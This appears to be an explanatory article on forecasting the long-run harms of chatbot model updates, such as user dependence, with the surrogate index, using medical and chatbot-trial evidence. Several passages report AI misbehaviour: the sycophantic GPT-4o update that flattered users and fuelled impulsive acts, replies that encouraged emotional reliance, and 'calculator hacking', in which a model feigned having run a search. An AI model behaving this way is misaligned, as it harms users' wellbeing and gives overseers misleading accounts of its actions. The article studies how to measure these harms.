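# Forecasting an AI model's long-run harms from short evaluations with the surrogate index

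## Long-run harms, short evaluations and the idea of a surrogate

The surrogate index is a statistical method for estimating the long-run effect of an intervention from its short-run effects. It relies on older records that include both people's early measurements and their eventual outcomes. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed it for problems such as judging a job-training programme without waiting nine years to see who is still in work. Companies that run AI chatbots have a similar problem. A model update, which replaces a deployed model with a new version, reaches every user, and some of the harm it might do would take months to appear.

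The decision to release an update takes far less time than that. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure that spring. Staff ran a candidate model through standard test questions and safety checks, and in-house experts spent time talking to it. The company then gave it to a small number of users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers and their patterns of use. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, did well on nearly all of this, although some of the expert testers thought its behaviour slightly off. OpenAI released it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later, because the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. In a first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much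 on short-term feedback". Employees interviewed for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) said that users in the trial had been more likely to come back daily to this version.

That fault came to light within a weekend because users complained loudly, but slower harms give no such signal. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, collect evidence on effects that grow or only emerge with continued use of a chatbot: emotional dependence, gradual shifts in belief, and deskilling (losing an ability through disuse). They point out that an evaluation confined to one conversation cannot detect a trend across many, such as a steady increase in mentions of dark thoughts over weeks, which would matter a great deal even if a single mention meant little. A user's immediate reaction may also be misleading. Osmonbekov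 (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reported on a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which suggested that chatting with a bot can feel pleasant yet leave people lonelier.

### What an experiment measures

Suppose that a company has a new version of its writing assistant and wants to know whether it will make people more dependent on the product. The long-run harm is a score from 0 to 100 on a questionnaire that users fill in after six months, with higher scores worse. One user, Ana, would score 46 after six months with the new model and 40 after six months with the old one. Another, Ben, would score 20 either way. Statisticians call these numbers potential outcomes, and every user has one for each model. The update's effect on Ana is 6 points and its effect on Ben is zero, so the average treatment effect across the two of them is 3. In symbols,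 if *Y*(1) is a user's score under the new model and *Y*(0) the score under the old,

average treatment effect = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)],

where E stands for the average over the population in question.

Nobody can observe both of Ana's scores. If she gets the new model, nobody sees the 40 she would have scored with the old one. The standard way around this is a randomised experiment, in which the company randomly assigns people to get the new model (the treatment group) or keep the old one (the control group). Because the assignment is random, the groups are similar on average in everything else, from loneliness to working hours, so the difference between their mean scores estimates the average treatment effect. Online companies call such an experiment an A/B test.

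Researchers outside the companies also run experiments of this kind. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference persisted two weeks after the fourteen-day group resumed using AI. This experiment compared using AI with going without it, whereas a developer choosing between two versions of a model would need a control group that uses the old version.

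Without random assignment, a comparison between users can be confounded, meaning that some third factor influences both which model people use (or how much they use it) and how they fare later. If the company in the example offered the new assistant to anyone who wanted it, the people who already relied on the product most might switch first. They would have high dependence scores six months later even if the update had no effect.

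Work on chatbots and loneliness shows how much this matters. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of a chatbot and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. They detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, dependence or the other two outcomes. Yet Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people in the study who fared worst were on average those who used ChatGPT the most. The study had not assigned anyone to heavy use, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have had more reason to talk to a chatbot. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a twelve-month study of more than 2,000 adults, found some support for both explanations. An increase in social chatbot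 use predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected instead predicted more chatbot use.

### How long experiments run

A six-month randomised experiment would answer the company's question about its writing assistant directly, but companies seldom wait that long to make a product decision. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who put the typical length of an experiment at between three days and three months. An earlier survey of 13 organisations, which the paper cites, found that most experiments last two weeks or less. At least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer, but these are exceptions. The randomised chatbot studies listed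 by Mitchell and colleagues last between three and twelve weeks, which is longer than the industry norm but still short for a harm like deskilling.

Cost and the pace of releases both make longer tests difficult. OpenAI reported five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly a year, or about one every ten weeks. At that rate, the company would ship two more updates before a six-month experiment on one update ended.

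A short test sometimes misjudges only the size of an effect. Sigerson and colleagues consulted experts who said that a change in how social media posts are ranked may take around a month to reach half its eventual effect on the number of daily visitors. Occasionally a short test also gets the direction wrong. Facebook once switched off several quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after one month, but less active after two years. The experts regarded such reversals as rare and thought they were overrepresented in the published literature because they make interesting reading. However, the experts' experience is mostly with business measures such as visits and revenue, where the short-run and long-run measures are often the same quantity counted at different dates. For harms such as dependence or lost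 skill, there is no such obvious quantity to measure in a two-week test.

### Surrogates in medicine

Medical researchers met this difficulty decades ago. A trial of a cancer drug is meant to show whether patients live longer, which can take years, but a scan can show within months whether a tumour has shrunk. Researchers then use tumour size as a surrogate, a short-run measure that stands in for a long-run outcome not yet observed. The usual justification is that patients whose tumours shrink live longer than those whose tumours do not.

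The biostatistician Ross Prentice argued for a stricter standard. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), he reserved the word "surrogate" for a measure that provides a valid test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the true outcome. In practice, this means that once we know how a patient's surrogate has developed, knowing which treatment the patient received adds no information about the risk of death. If the surrogate is tumour response, two patients with the same response must face the same death rate whichever drug they took. A drug with life-threatening side effects breaks this condition because it can cause deaths that are unrelated to the tumour.

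It follows that a measure is a surrogate only for a particular outcome and a particular set of treatments. In Prentice's own example, blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when doctors compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to do so when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) makes the same point about checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that act through the immune system. Patients whose tumours respond to these drugs do live longer, but across 24 randomised trials the correlation between a drug's effect on tumour response and its effect on survival was a modest 0.57. What doctors had learned about tumour response from chemotherapy did not automatically apply to drugs that work differently.

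Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how often a measure would meet his condition. He cited a large prevention trial in which the treated group had better blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol, but did not have the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. The condition is also hard to check, because a direct test requires data on the treatment, the surrogate and the long-run outcome for the same people, and collecting those data means running the long trial that the surrogate was meant to replace.

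### The anti-arrhythmic drugs

The best-known failure of a surrogate came to light in the same year as Prentice's paper. Heart attack survivors who have frequent premature heartbeats are at greater risk of sudden death. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. Doctors were prescribing drugs of this class to hundreds of thousands of patients a year, according to DeMets and colleagues, although nobody had established that suppressing the beats saved lives.

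The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this assumption. Its investigators first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients and kept the 1,727 whose premature beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue on an active drug or take a placebo, so the treatment had already improved the surrogate in everyone they compared. *Preliminary report* (1989) found that after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 percent), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0 percent). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, which Journal Watch (1991) summarised, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died.

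*Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), the investigators' final analysis, attributes 43 deaths among patients on the drugs to arrhythmia, compared with 16 among those on placebo, so the drugs increased the kind of death they were supposed to prevent. Other cardiac deaths were also more common on the drugs, with 17 compared with 5 on placebo. The investigators could not explain how the drugs caused the deaths. The non-fatal events they recorded, including fainting, angina and heart failure, were equally common in both groups, so adding these measures to the surrogate would probably have given no warning.

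### Two samples

The surrogate index adapts the medical idea in two ways. It combines several surrogates into one prediction, and it learns how the surrogates relate to the outcome from a separate data set. The experimental sample consists of users whom the company has randomly given the old or the new model. The company has measured their surrogates over a few days or weeks, but their long-run outcomes have not happened yet. The historical sample, which Athey and colleagues call the observational sample, consists of past users whose early measures and long-run outcomes are both on file. For the writing assistant, the two samples would look like this.

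| | Experimental sample | Historical sample |
|---|---|---|
| User's characteristics before treatment | Observed | Observed |
| Old or new model, assigned at random | Observed | Missing |
| Surrogates (early measures) | Observed | Observed |
| Long-run harm, such as dependence at six months | Missing | Observed |

The company needs both samples to forecast the update's long-run effect. The experiment shows how the update changes the surrogates, and the historical sample shows how much harm has tended to follow given values of them. The analyst uses the historical sample to predict each experimental user's long-run outcome from that user's surrogates and prior characteristics. This prediction is the surrogate index, and the forecast effect of the update is the average index in the treatment group minus the average in the control group. Both samples must contain the same surrogate measures.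 If the company recorded hours of use for past users but only the number of sessions for current ones, it would first have to find a measure common to both.

The forecast also assumes that the update affects long-run harm only through the measured surrogates (surrogacy) and that the surrogates predict harm in the experiment as they did in the past (comparability). CAST shows why these assumptions matter. A historical sample of untreated heart patients would have correctly linked fewer premature beats to fewer sudden deaths, and an experiment would have shown that the drugs reduced the beats. Together, they would have wrongly forecast that the drugs would save lives. More records of untreated patients would have made that forecast more precise but no more accurate.

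Nearly all tests of the index against known long-run results concern earnings and employment, health, or engagement with online products. Athey and colleagues tested it on a job-training programme in California. Sigerson and colleagues draw on platforms that mostly want to predict how many people will still be using a service months later. They mention only in passing that changes to a chatbot's model or instructions may pose a similar problem. No published study appears to apply the index to a long-run harm of a deployed AI model.

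## Choosing the harm to forecast and the early measures

Before using the surrogate index, a developer has to decide what counts as harm. This means choosing an outcome and a scale for it, a date on which to measure it, a unit to average over (such as users or conversations), and an existing model to compare with the new one. The developer should choose the surrogates last, because a measure that predicts one harm may be useless for another. For example, frequent use in the first two weeks might well predict dependence on a chatbot, but it would not predict whether users can still write a decent letter without help.

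### The harm and its scale

Mitchell and colleagues sort the long-run effects of chatbots into four groups. Two of these are socio-affective effects, which concern feelings and relationships, and epistemic effects, which concern what people believe and value.

| Group | Examples | Why the effect takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-affective | Attachment to the chatbot as if to a person; emotional reliance that crowds out other people | Bonds strengthen as the system remembers past conversations; social habits shift only with sustained use |
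| Cognitive | Loss of skill; too much trust in the system's answers | Skills fade through lack of practice; trust drifts as a habit forms |
| Epistemic | Entrenched delusions; converging political or moral views; persuasion spread over many sessions; drifting goals | Small shifts add up, and a long shared history can make a system's replies riskier |
| Clinical | New or worsening anxiety, depression or suicidal thoughts; compulsive use | Symptoms and use escalate gradually |

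Dependence, the harm in the writing-assistant example, appears in this table both as a socio-affective effect, when a person relies on a chatbot for comfort, and as a clinical one, when a person is unable to stop using it. The two require different questionnaires. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) studies the inability to stop, which it calls problematic use and defines as use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with other parts of life. Participants rated their agreement with ten statements, such as "I become fully absorbed when using AI conversational agents", on a five-point scale.

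Heavy use alone does not meet that definition, because someone who consults a chatbot forty times a day for work may be able to stop. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue more generally in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that a change in users is not in itself evidence of harm, since good advice is supposed to change what people do. Assessors have to name an adverse outcome and then examine how it relates to use of the AI system. If the company forecast only hours of use at six months, it would be forecasting commercial success as much as harm.

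Small changes to a questionnaire also matter. Suh and colleagues took their statements from an existing scale but dropped two, added one and changed the answer options, and they warn that their scores therefore cannot be compared with published cut-offs. A company using the surrogate index would have to settle the wording before surveying the historical sample and keep it for any later check on the forecast. Otherwise it would predict a score on one questionnaire and check it against a score on another.

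Asking people is the wrong way to measure some harms. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, review evidence that people who use AI to cover a gap in their skills can gain a false sense of competence while their real understanding weakens. A questionnaire about confidence could then show an improvement even though their understanding had weakened. To measure deskilling, a company would need to have people do a task without the assistant.

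Researchers could have a language model infer each user's state from the text of the conversations instead of using surveys and tests, but Mitchell and colleagues regard such scores as weak, context-specific approximations unless they are properly validated. A user who never mentions loneliness may still be lonely. If the surrogates come from the same conversations as the outcome, scoring errors would affect both and make the early measures look more predictive than they are.

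### The date, the unit and the comparison

The study by Suh and colleagues drew its participants from a 2024 experiment that shows how hard it is to choose when to measure a harm. For five weeks, 89 people used one of four commercial chatbots for at least ten minutes a day in social and emotional scenarios, such as talking through personal struggles, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. The first group reported growing more attached to the chatbot, but neither group reported a measurable increase in dependency. Five weeks may have been too short for dependency to develop, or the chatbots may not have caused any.

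Effects can also appear after the experiment has ended. In the trial in which people gave up AI assistants for two weeks, Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in participants' sense of competence and autonomy at the end of that period, but they did find one after another two weeks.

The company's records limit how far ahead it can forecast. To predict harm at six months, it needs past users whose early behaviour it logged and whom it surveyed six months later. If it updates the chatbot every ten weeks, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, those people will have used at least three versions of the model by then.

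The choice of unit can change the answer considerably. Suppose that 90 out of 100 users hold one conversation a day and the other ten hold eleven each. Those ten users hold 110 of the 200 daily conversations, so they carry 55 percent of the weight in an average over conversations but only 10 percent in an average over users. The user is the natural unit for dependence, because dependence is a condition of a person and builds up across conversations.

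An average over users can hide serious harm to a few. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), which combines data from a chatbot platform with a randomised trial, reports that most users had fairly neutral or practical conversations, while a small group of heavy users often had emotional ones. The paper also found more markers of emotional dependence among the most intensive users, such as the top tenth. A company could therefore compute a separate forecast for people who were heavy users before the update. It should choose such groups in advance, because badly designed subgroup analyses produce unreliable findings, as Li and colleagues note.

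Some harms do not show up in any average over users. If a man spends his evenings with a chatbot instead of his friends, the friends may become lonelier, but neither the historical nor the experimental sample includes them. Denton and colleagues describe wider effects of this sort: people who get answers from AI may contribute less to shared sources of knowledge, and creative work may become more alike as many people draw on the same systems. If such an effect reached everyone equally, the experiment would show no difference between users of the old model and users of the new one, because both groups would, for example, read the same forums with fewer contributions.

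The method also misses very rare events, but for a different reason. If an update pushed one user in 100,000 from the bottom of a 100-point harm scale to the top, the average would rise by a thousandth of a point. No experiment of ordinary size could distinguish that rise from chance, even though the event might be a suicide attempt. Such harms need incident reports and individual investigation.

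The comparison model determines what the forecast effect means. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot (one that flatters and agrees), a challenging one, a neutral one or no chatbot at all. Comparing the sycophantic group with the group that had no chatbot measures the effect of using such a product, while comparing it with the neutral group measures the effect of the sycophancy, which is closer to the question a developer faces when it revises a model. For a model update, the right comparison is normally the version that users would otherwise have kept, with its existing instructions and memory features. If the company changes those at the same time, the experiment will measure the combined effect of all the changes.

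### From the model's replies to the user's state

An update to a chatbot can harm its users in three steps. The new model replies differently, people then use it differently, and eventually their state of mind or abilities change. A developer can take early measurements at any of these steps.

| Candidate surrogate | What it measures | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of replies that encourage dependence or flatter the user | Model behaviour | Automated grading of replies |
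| Sessions per day; hours of use | Pattern of use | Product logs |
| Share of conversations that seek emotional support | Pattern of use | Classification of users' messages |
| Number of personal disclosures | Pattern of use | Classification of users' messages |
| Enjoyment of a conversation; thumbs-up ratings | User's immediate reaction | Ratings in the product |
| Loneliness, or distress at losing the chatbot, after two weeks | User's state | Survey |
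| Performance on a task without AI after two weeks | User's ability | Test |

Measures of model behaviour are the quickest to collect, and the company can obtain some before any user sees the new model, but they are the furthest removed from harm. The same warm reply may comfort one person and draw another into spending every evening with the chatbot. Surveys and tests are much closer to the outcome, but people have to agree to take part. Even logs can be hard to obtain outside the company that owns them. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, only 326 of the 625 participants shared data on their ChatGPT use.

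A surrogate from the middle of the chain may miss effects that bypass it. For example, a model could strengthen a user's delusion without making them talk to it more often, so their number of sessions per day would not change.

### Forecasting the model's replies

The most thorough published attempt to forecast a chatbot's behaviour before release covers only the first link. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at OpenAI called deployment simulation. The researchers took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user message. The candidate model then wrote the next reply, and a language-model grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. The proportion of bad replies was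 the forecast for the released product. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on real traffic to check how accurate the forecast had been.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, held between August 2025 and March 2026. They fixed their final forecasts for the newest model, GPT-5.4, after its release but before looking at the results. Their analysis of the earlier models was retrospective.

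The simulation was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a collection of difficult prompts that had provoked bad replies in the past. Among the types of disallowed content that both methods covered, there were 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 percent), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54 percent). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was right for 84 percent of changes of at least that size.

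The forecasts were less precise about the rates themselves. Most were within a factor of two to five of the true rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors, including this one, to differences between the simulated environment and the real product, which better engineering might remove.

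A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, would have scored no worse on average over the 20 categories. The simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 categories and less accurate in nine. Its advantage was in the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and it was more accurate in eight of those. A developer most needs to know about these large changes, but can't tell in advance which categories will have them.

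One of the 20 categories, "emotional reliance", bears directly on dependence. It covers replies that encouraged harmful dependency or exclusivity, or that manipulated the user's relationship with the assistant. The previous model had produced 12.6 of these per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 10.6 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 32.1, about two and a half times the previous model's rate.

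Even a perfect forecast of the rate would not have shown how these replies affected users. At 32.1 per 100,000, someone who received ten replies a day would get one that encouraged emotional dependence about every ten months, if such replies were spread evenly. They are surely not, because some tasks, such as fixing a spreadsheet, give a chatbot few occasions to encourage dependence. To learn who received these replies and what they did next, the company would have to follow individual users.

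The simulation also excludes changes in how people use the product, because every sampled conversation began with a user of the old model and the simulation ended after one new reply. If the new model were so agreeable that people started confiding in it at night, the sample would not include those conversations. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the results. They also found that differences between old and new users' conversations caused less of the error than flaws in the simulated environment. However, they checked the GPT-5.4 forecasts against traffic from the second and third weeks after release, when any slow change in habits would barely have begun.

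The results of a simulation also cannot serve directly as surrogates, because the index requires a value for each user in the experiment and no user received the simulated replies. The company could instead run the same graders on the replies each user actually received. Simulation would still help it decide which kinds of reply to count.

### What happened to users over several weeks

Evidence on the later links comes mainly from randomised trials in which people talked to chatbots repeatedly. Few of these trials were designed to test surrogates, but some measured the same thing early and late, which gives some idea of how well an early measurement predicts a later one.

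The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues offers little help here. It detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any outcome, so there was no detected effect for an early measure to predict.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found much clearer effects by changing the model's personality directly. They adjusted the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to one that joked, shared "personal" details and showed an interest in the user as a friend might. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version and to either emotional or political topics, and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

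After the first conversation, people rated the friendly, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the friendly versions less engaging over time and the cold ones more engaging. A developer that relied on the first ratings would have overestimated the lasting appeal of friendliness almost threefold. Helpfulness ratings barely differed between the friendly and cold versions at any stage, so an early comparison of helpfulness would have been accurate.

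Participants became more attached to the chatbot while enjoying it less. Each week, the researchers asked them how sad they felt when conversations ended. This separation distress was about 6 points higher on average with the friendly versions and rose faster over the month. About 23 percent of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cold one, one additional person developed this pattern. Average scores for emotional and social health showed no effect of friendliness, so a company that had chosen general well-being as its outcome would have found no harm.

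Early enjoyment can still be useful as a surrogate. The friendly versions produced more enjoyment at the start and more distress later, so across the versions, early appeal was a warning sign. A surrogate has to predict the harm, but it doesn't have to resemble it or rise and fall with it over time. A company with the right historical data could learn that unusually enjoyable models tend to be followed by more distress. The risk is that a company without such data will assume enjoyment is a good sign.

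In this trial, attachment peaked with the moderately friendly version and was lower with the friendliest, so a forecast that assumed a linear relationship between warmth and attachment would have been wrong for the friendliest version. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model. A survey in the second week would have missed that rise, and it may never occur among users of a commercial chatbot, who have no planned last day.

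The topic of conversation gave a more dependable early signal. After the first week, people assigned to emotional topics scored 7 points higher on reliance than people assigned to political ones. Reliance meant wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on its advice or information. After four weeks the difference was 10 points, so the early measure had the right sign and understated the later effect by less than a third. Participants with emotional topics also ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health. Outside a trial, people choose their own topics, and those who seek comfort from a chatbot may already be unhappy.

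*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a trial in which participants in the chatbot groups held twelve conversations over three weeks about personal problems of their choosing. The researchers could detect the harm named in the title because they asked participants about their social lives and whether they felt understood by other people, as well as how helpful the chatbot was. A developer that collected only ratings of its own product would not have measured this harm, however long it waited. About one in six participants in the chatbot groups did not finish all twelve sessions, even though they were paid.

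A shorter trial shows an early difference shrinking within days. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered previous conversations, another's knew the participants' answers to a survey, and a third's had no personal information. Personalisation made no difference to most outcomes, including how close people felt to the chatbot. But after the first session, people with either personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice than the third group. In the survey group, this gap narrowed to an estimated half of its original size, roughly, by the fifth day, so a one-day test would have exaggerated the lasting difference.

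That first-day gap also illustrates the problem of packages. The chatbot with a memory differed from the plain one before it had anything to remember. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the instructions they had given both personalised chatbots on how to tailor their replies.

Logs and questionnaires can disagree. By participants' own accounts in the five-day study, the chatbot with a memory did not lead them to reveal more about themselves. But the number of personal details in their messages rose faster in that group than in the group without personalisation. The company should use logs to learn what people do, but it has to ask them to learn how they feel about it, so it may need both.

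None of these trials lasted longer than four weeks, so they cannot show whether early effects predict effects at six months. Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 participants from the 2024 study again a year later, but did not run a new experiment. Participants who had reported stronger motives of any kind for using AI (escaping stress, company, entertainment or getting things done) scored higher on problematic use at the follow-up. Turning to AI to manage feelings and difficulties accounted for much more of this association than frequency of use did, even among people with purely practical motives. However, the researchers asked about emotional use and frequency only in the follow-up survey, when they also measured problematic use. The study therefore suggests what a company might look for early on, but does not show that emotional use in the first weeks comes before problematic use.

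### Dependence on a chatbot at six months

Suppose the company behind the writing assistant also runs a general-purpose chatbot and is about to replace its current model with a new version. It randomly assigns some users to the new version and others to the current one. The long-run harm, *Y*, is each user's dependence score six months after the experiment starts. As with the writing assistant, the score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is worse.

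The company might build the score from ten statements like those used by Suh and colleagues, averaging answers given on a scale of 1 to 5 and rescaling the average to run from 0 to 100. A user who moved one step towards agreement on a single statement would then gain 2.5 points. The writing assistant's update raised Ana's score by 6 points, which is between two and three such steps. Whether that is serious depends on where the user started and which statements changed, so the company should decide before the experiment how large an increase it would tolerate.

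It collects two surrogates during an evaluation window of two weeks:

- *S*₁, the number of sessions per day, where a session is an uninterrupted stretch of conversation with the chatbot;
- *S*₂, the share of the user's conversations that seek emotional support, from 0 to 1.

If a user opens 42 sessions in the fourteen days, *S*₁ is 3. If 9 of their 45 conversations seek emotional support, *S*₂ is 0.2. The company also has data on each user from before the experiment, such as age and previous use. Age was the only personal characteristic that Suh and colleagues found reliably related to problematic use.

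To compute both surrogates, the company has to decide how long a pause must be to end a session, and what value of *S*₂ to give someone who has no conversations. A classifier should label a conversation as emotional from the user's messages alone. If it also used the replies, a warmer model could raise *S*₂ without any change in what users were looking for.

The reasons for choosing these two measures are good but not conclusive. The heaviest users show more signs of dependence, and emotional conversations increased reliance in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. But seeking support is not in itself a harm, and many people may benefit from it. Both measures also describe the middle link, the pattern of use, so they do not capture what the model says or how users feel after two weeks.

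The company's historical sample is last year's users. It logged their first two weeks in the same way, and they answered the same ten questions six months later. For the people in the experiment, the company has *S*₁ and *S*₂ after two weeks, but it must decide about the release long before it can observe *Y*.

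## Computing the linear surrogate index

The company needs a regression and three assumptions to forecast dependence at six months from two weeks of logs. Athey and colleagues state the assumptions using four variables. *W* is 1 for a user with the new model and 0 for a user with the old one. *S* is the surrogates, here sessions per day and the share of conversations that seek emotional support. *Y* is the long-run harm, and *X* is the user's characteristics before the experiment. Each user has two potential outcomes, *Y*(1) and *Y*(0), and two potential values of the surrogates, *S*(1) and *S*(0).

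### The three assumptions

In the table, *A* ⊥ *B* given *C* means that among people with the same *C*, knowing *A* gives no information about *B*. Pr stands for probability.

| Assumption | Independence condition | Overlap condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfounded assignment | In the experiment, *W* ⊥ (*Y*(0), *Y*(1), *S*(0), *S*(1)) given *X* | 0 < Pr(*W* = 1 given *X*) < 1 |
| Surrogacy | In the experiment, *W* ⊥ *Y* given *S* and *X* | 0 < Pr(*W* = 1 given *S* and *X*) < 1 |
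| Comparability | Sample (experimental or historical) ⊥ *Y* given *S* and *X* | Pr(experimental sample given *S* and *X*) < 1 |

Unconfounded assignment means that, among users with the same characteristics, the model a user gets is unrelated to how that user would behave or fare under either model. Random assignment guarantees this. The overlap condition requires that every kind of user have some chance of getting each model. If the company kept everyone over 65 on the old model, it could not learn from the experiment how the new one affects them. Even after random assignment, the company can bias the comparison by dropping users who held no conversations in the two weeks, for whom *S*₂ has no natural value. If the new model had driven more users away, those who remained in the two groups would no longer be alike.

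Surrogacy is Prentice's condition with prior characteristics added. It requires that two users with the same surrogates and characteristics face the same risk of dependence, even if one uses the new model and the other uses the old one. The overlap condition ensures that such pairs exist by requiring users of both models at every value of the surrogates.

It must also make no difference how a user came to open three sessions a day. In Development Impact's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, the World Bank economist David McKenzie illustrates this with wage subsidies for young women in Jordan. Some women work whether or not they get a subsidy, some work only while they get one, and others never work. The surrogate is early employment, and in past records women who had a job at 23 usually had one at 30. But a subsidy raises early employment only among women who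 would not otherwise work, and for them a job at 23 is a poor guide to employment at 30. A chatbot update could similarly increase sessions mainly among people for whom frequent use does not lead to dependence.

Comparability means that the surrogates and characteristics predict dependence in the experiment exactly as they did among last year's users. Its overlap condition requires every combination of surrogates and characteristics in the experiment to occur in the historical sample. If the new model led some people to open 20 sessions a day and nobody last year opened more than 12, the company would have no historical data on such people. *Adaptive experiments with observational data* (2026) explains that this condition restricts the index to combinations for which the historical data can determine it. Regression software does not enforce the restriction and will extend the line to 20 sessions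 without warning.

Surrogacy and comparability are easy to confuse because both, as *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes them, require a constant relationship between short-run and long-run outcomes. Surrogacy requires the relationship to be the same for the treatment and control groups, while comparability requires it to be the same for past and current users.

### Why the effect on the index equals the long-run effect

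The short-to-long mapping *m* gives the average long-run outcome of past users with particular surrogates and characteristics:

*m*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*, historical sample].

A user's surrogate index is *m*(*S*, *X*), the value of this function for that user. To see why the index is enough, consider only those users in the experiment who share the same prior characteristics, so that *X* can drop out of the notation. For either model *w*:

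1. E[*Y*(*w*)] = E[*Y* | *W* = *w*], because assignment is unconfounded. The users who got model *w* are representative of everyone.
2. E[*Y* | *W* = *w*] = E[ E[*Y* | *S*, *W* = *w*] | *W* = *w* ]. This is arithmetic: the average over all users of model *w* is the average of the averages at each value of the surrogates, weighted by how many users have that value.
3. E[*Y* | *S*, *W* = *w*] = E[*Y* | *S*], by surrogacy. The inner average is the same for both models.
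4. E[*Y* | *S*] = *m*(*S*), by comparability. The inner average is also the same as it was for past users.

Together these steps give E[*Y*(*w*)] = E[*m*(*S*) | *W* = *w*]. Subtracting the result for the old model from the result for the new one gives

E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)] = E[*m*(*S*) | *W* = 1] − E[*m*(*S*) | *W* = 0].

The left side is the long-run effect, which nobody has observed, and the right side is the difference in the average index between the two groups, which the company can calculate today. To complete the proof, we repeat the argument for each set of characteristics and average the results over the users in the experiment.

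The two samples can't show whether steps 3 and 4 are justified. For example, an update could add five points to every user's dependence without changing how often people open the chatbot or what they talk about. The historical sample predates the update, and the experimental sample would look the same as it would for a harmless update, so the company would forecast no effect. Athey and colleagues prove that the independence conditions have no testable implications in data of this kind. Chen and Ritzwoller (2022), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects*, add that no statistical test can reliably detect even slight failures of the assumptions, however large the samples. A close fit in the historical sample shows only that the surrogates predicted dependence among past users. The company can, however, check overlap by comparing the range of the surrogates in the two samples.

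### From regression to forecast

The calculation takes three steps.

1. In the historical sample, regress the long-run outcome on the surrogates and prior characteristics: *Y* = *a* + *b*₁*S*₁ + *b*₂*S*₂ + *cX* + error.
2. Use the fitted equation to predict *Y* for every user in the experiment, whichever model that user has. This prediction is the user's surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average index in the control group from the average index in the treatment group.

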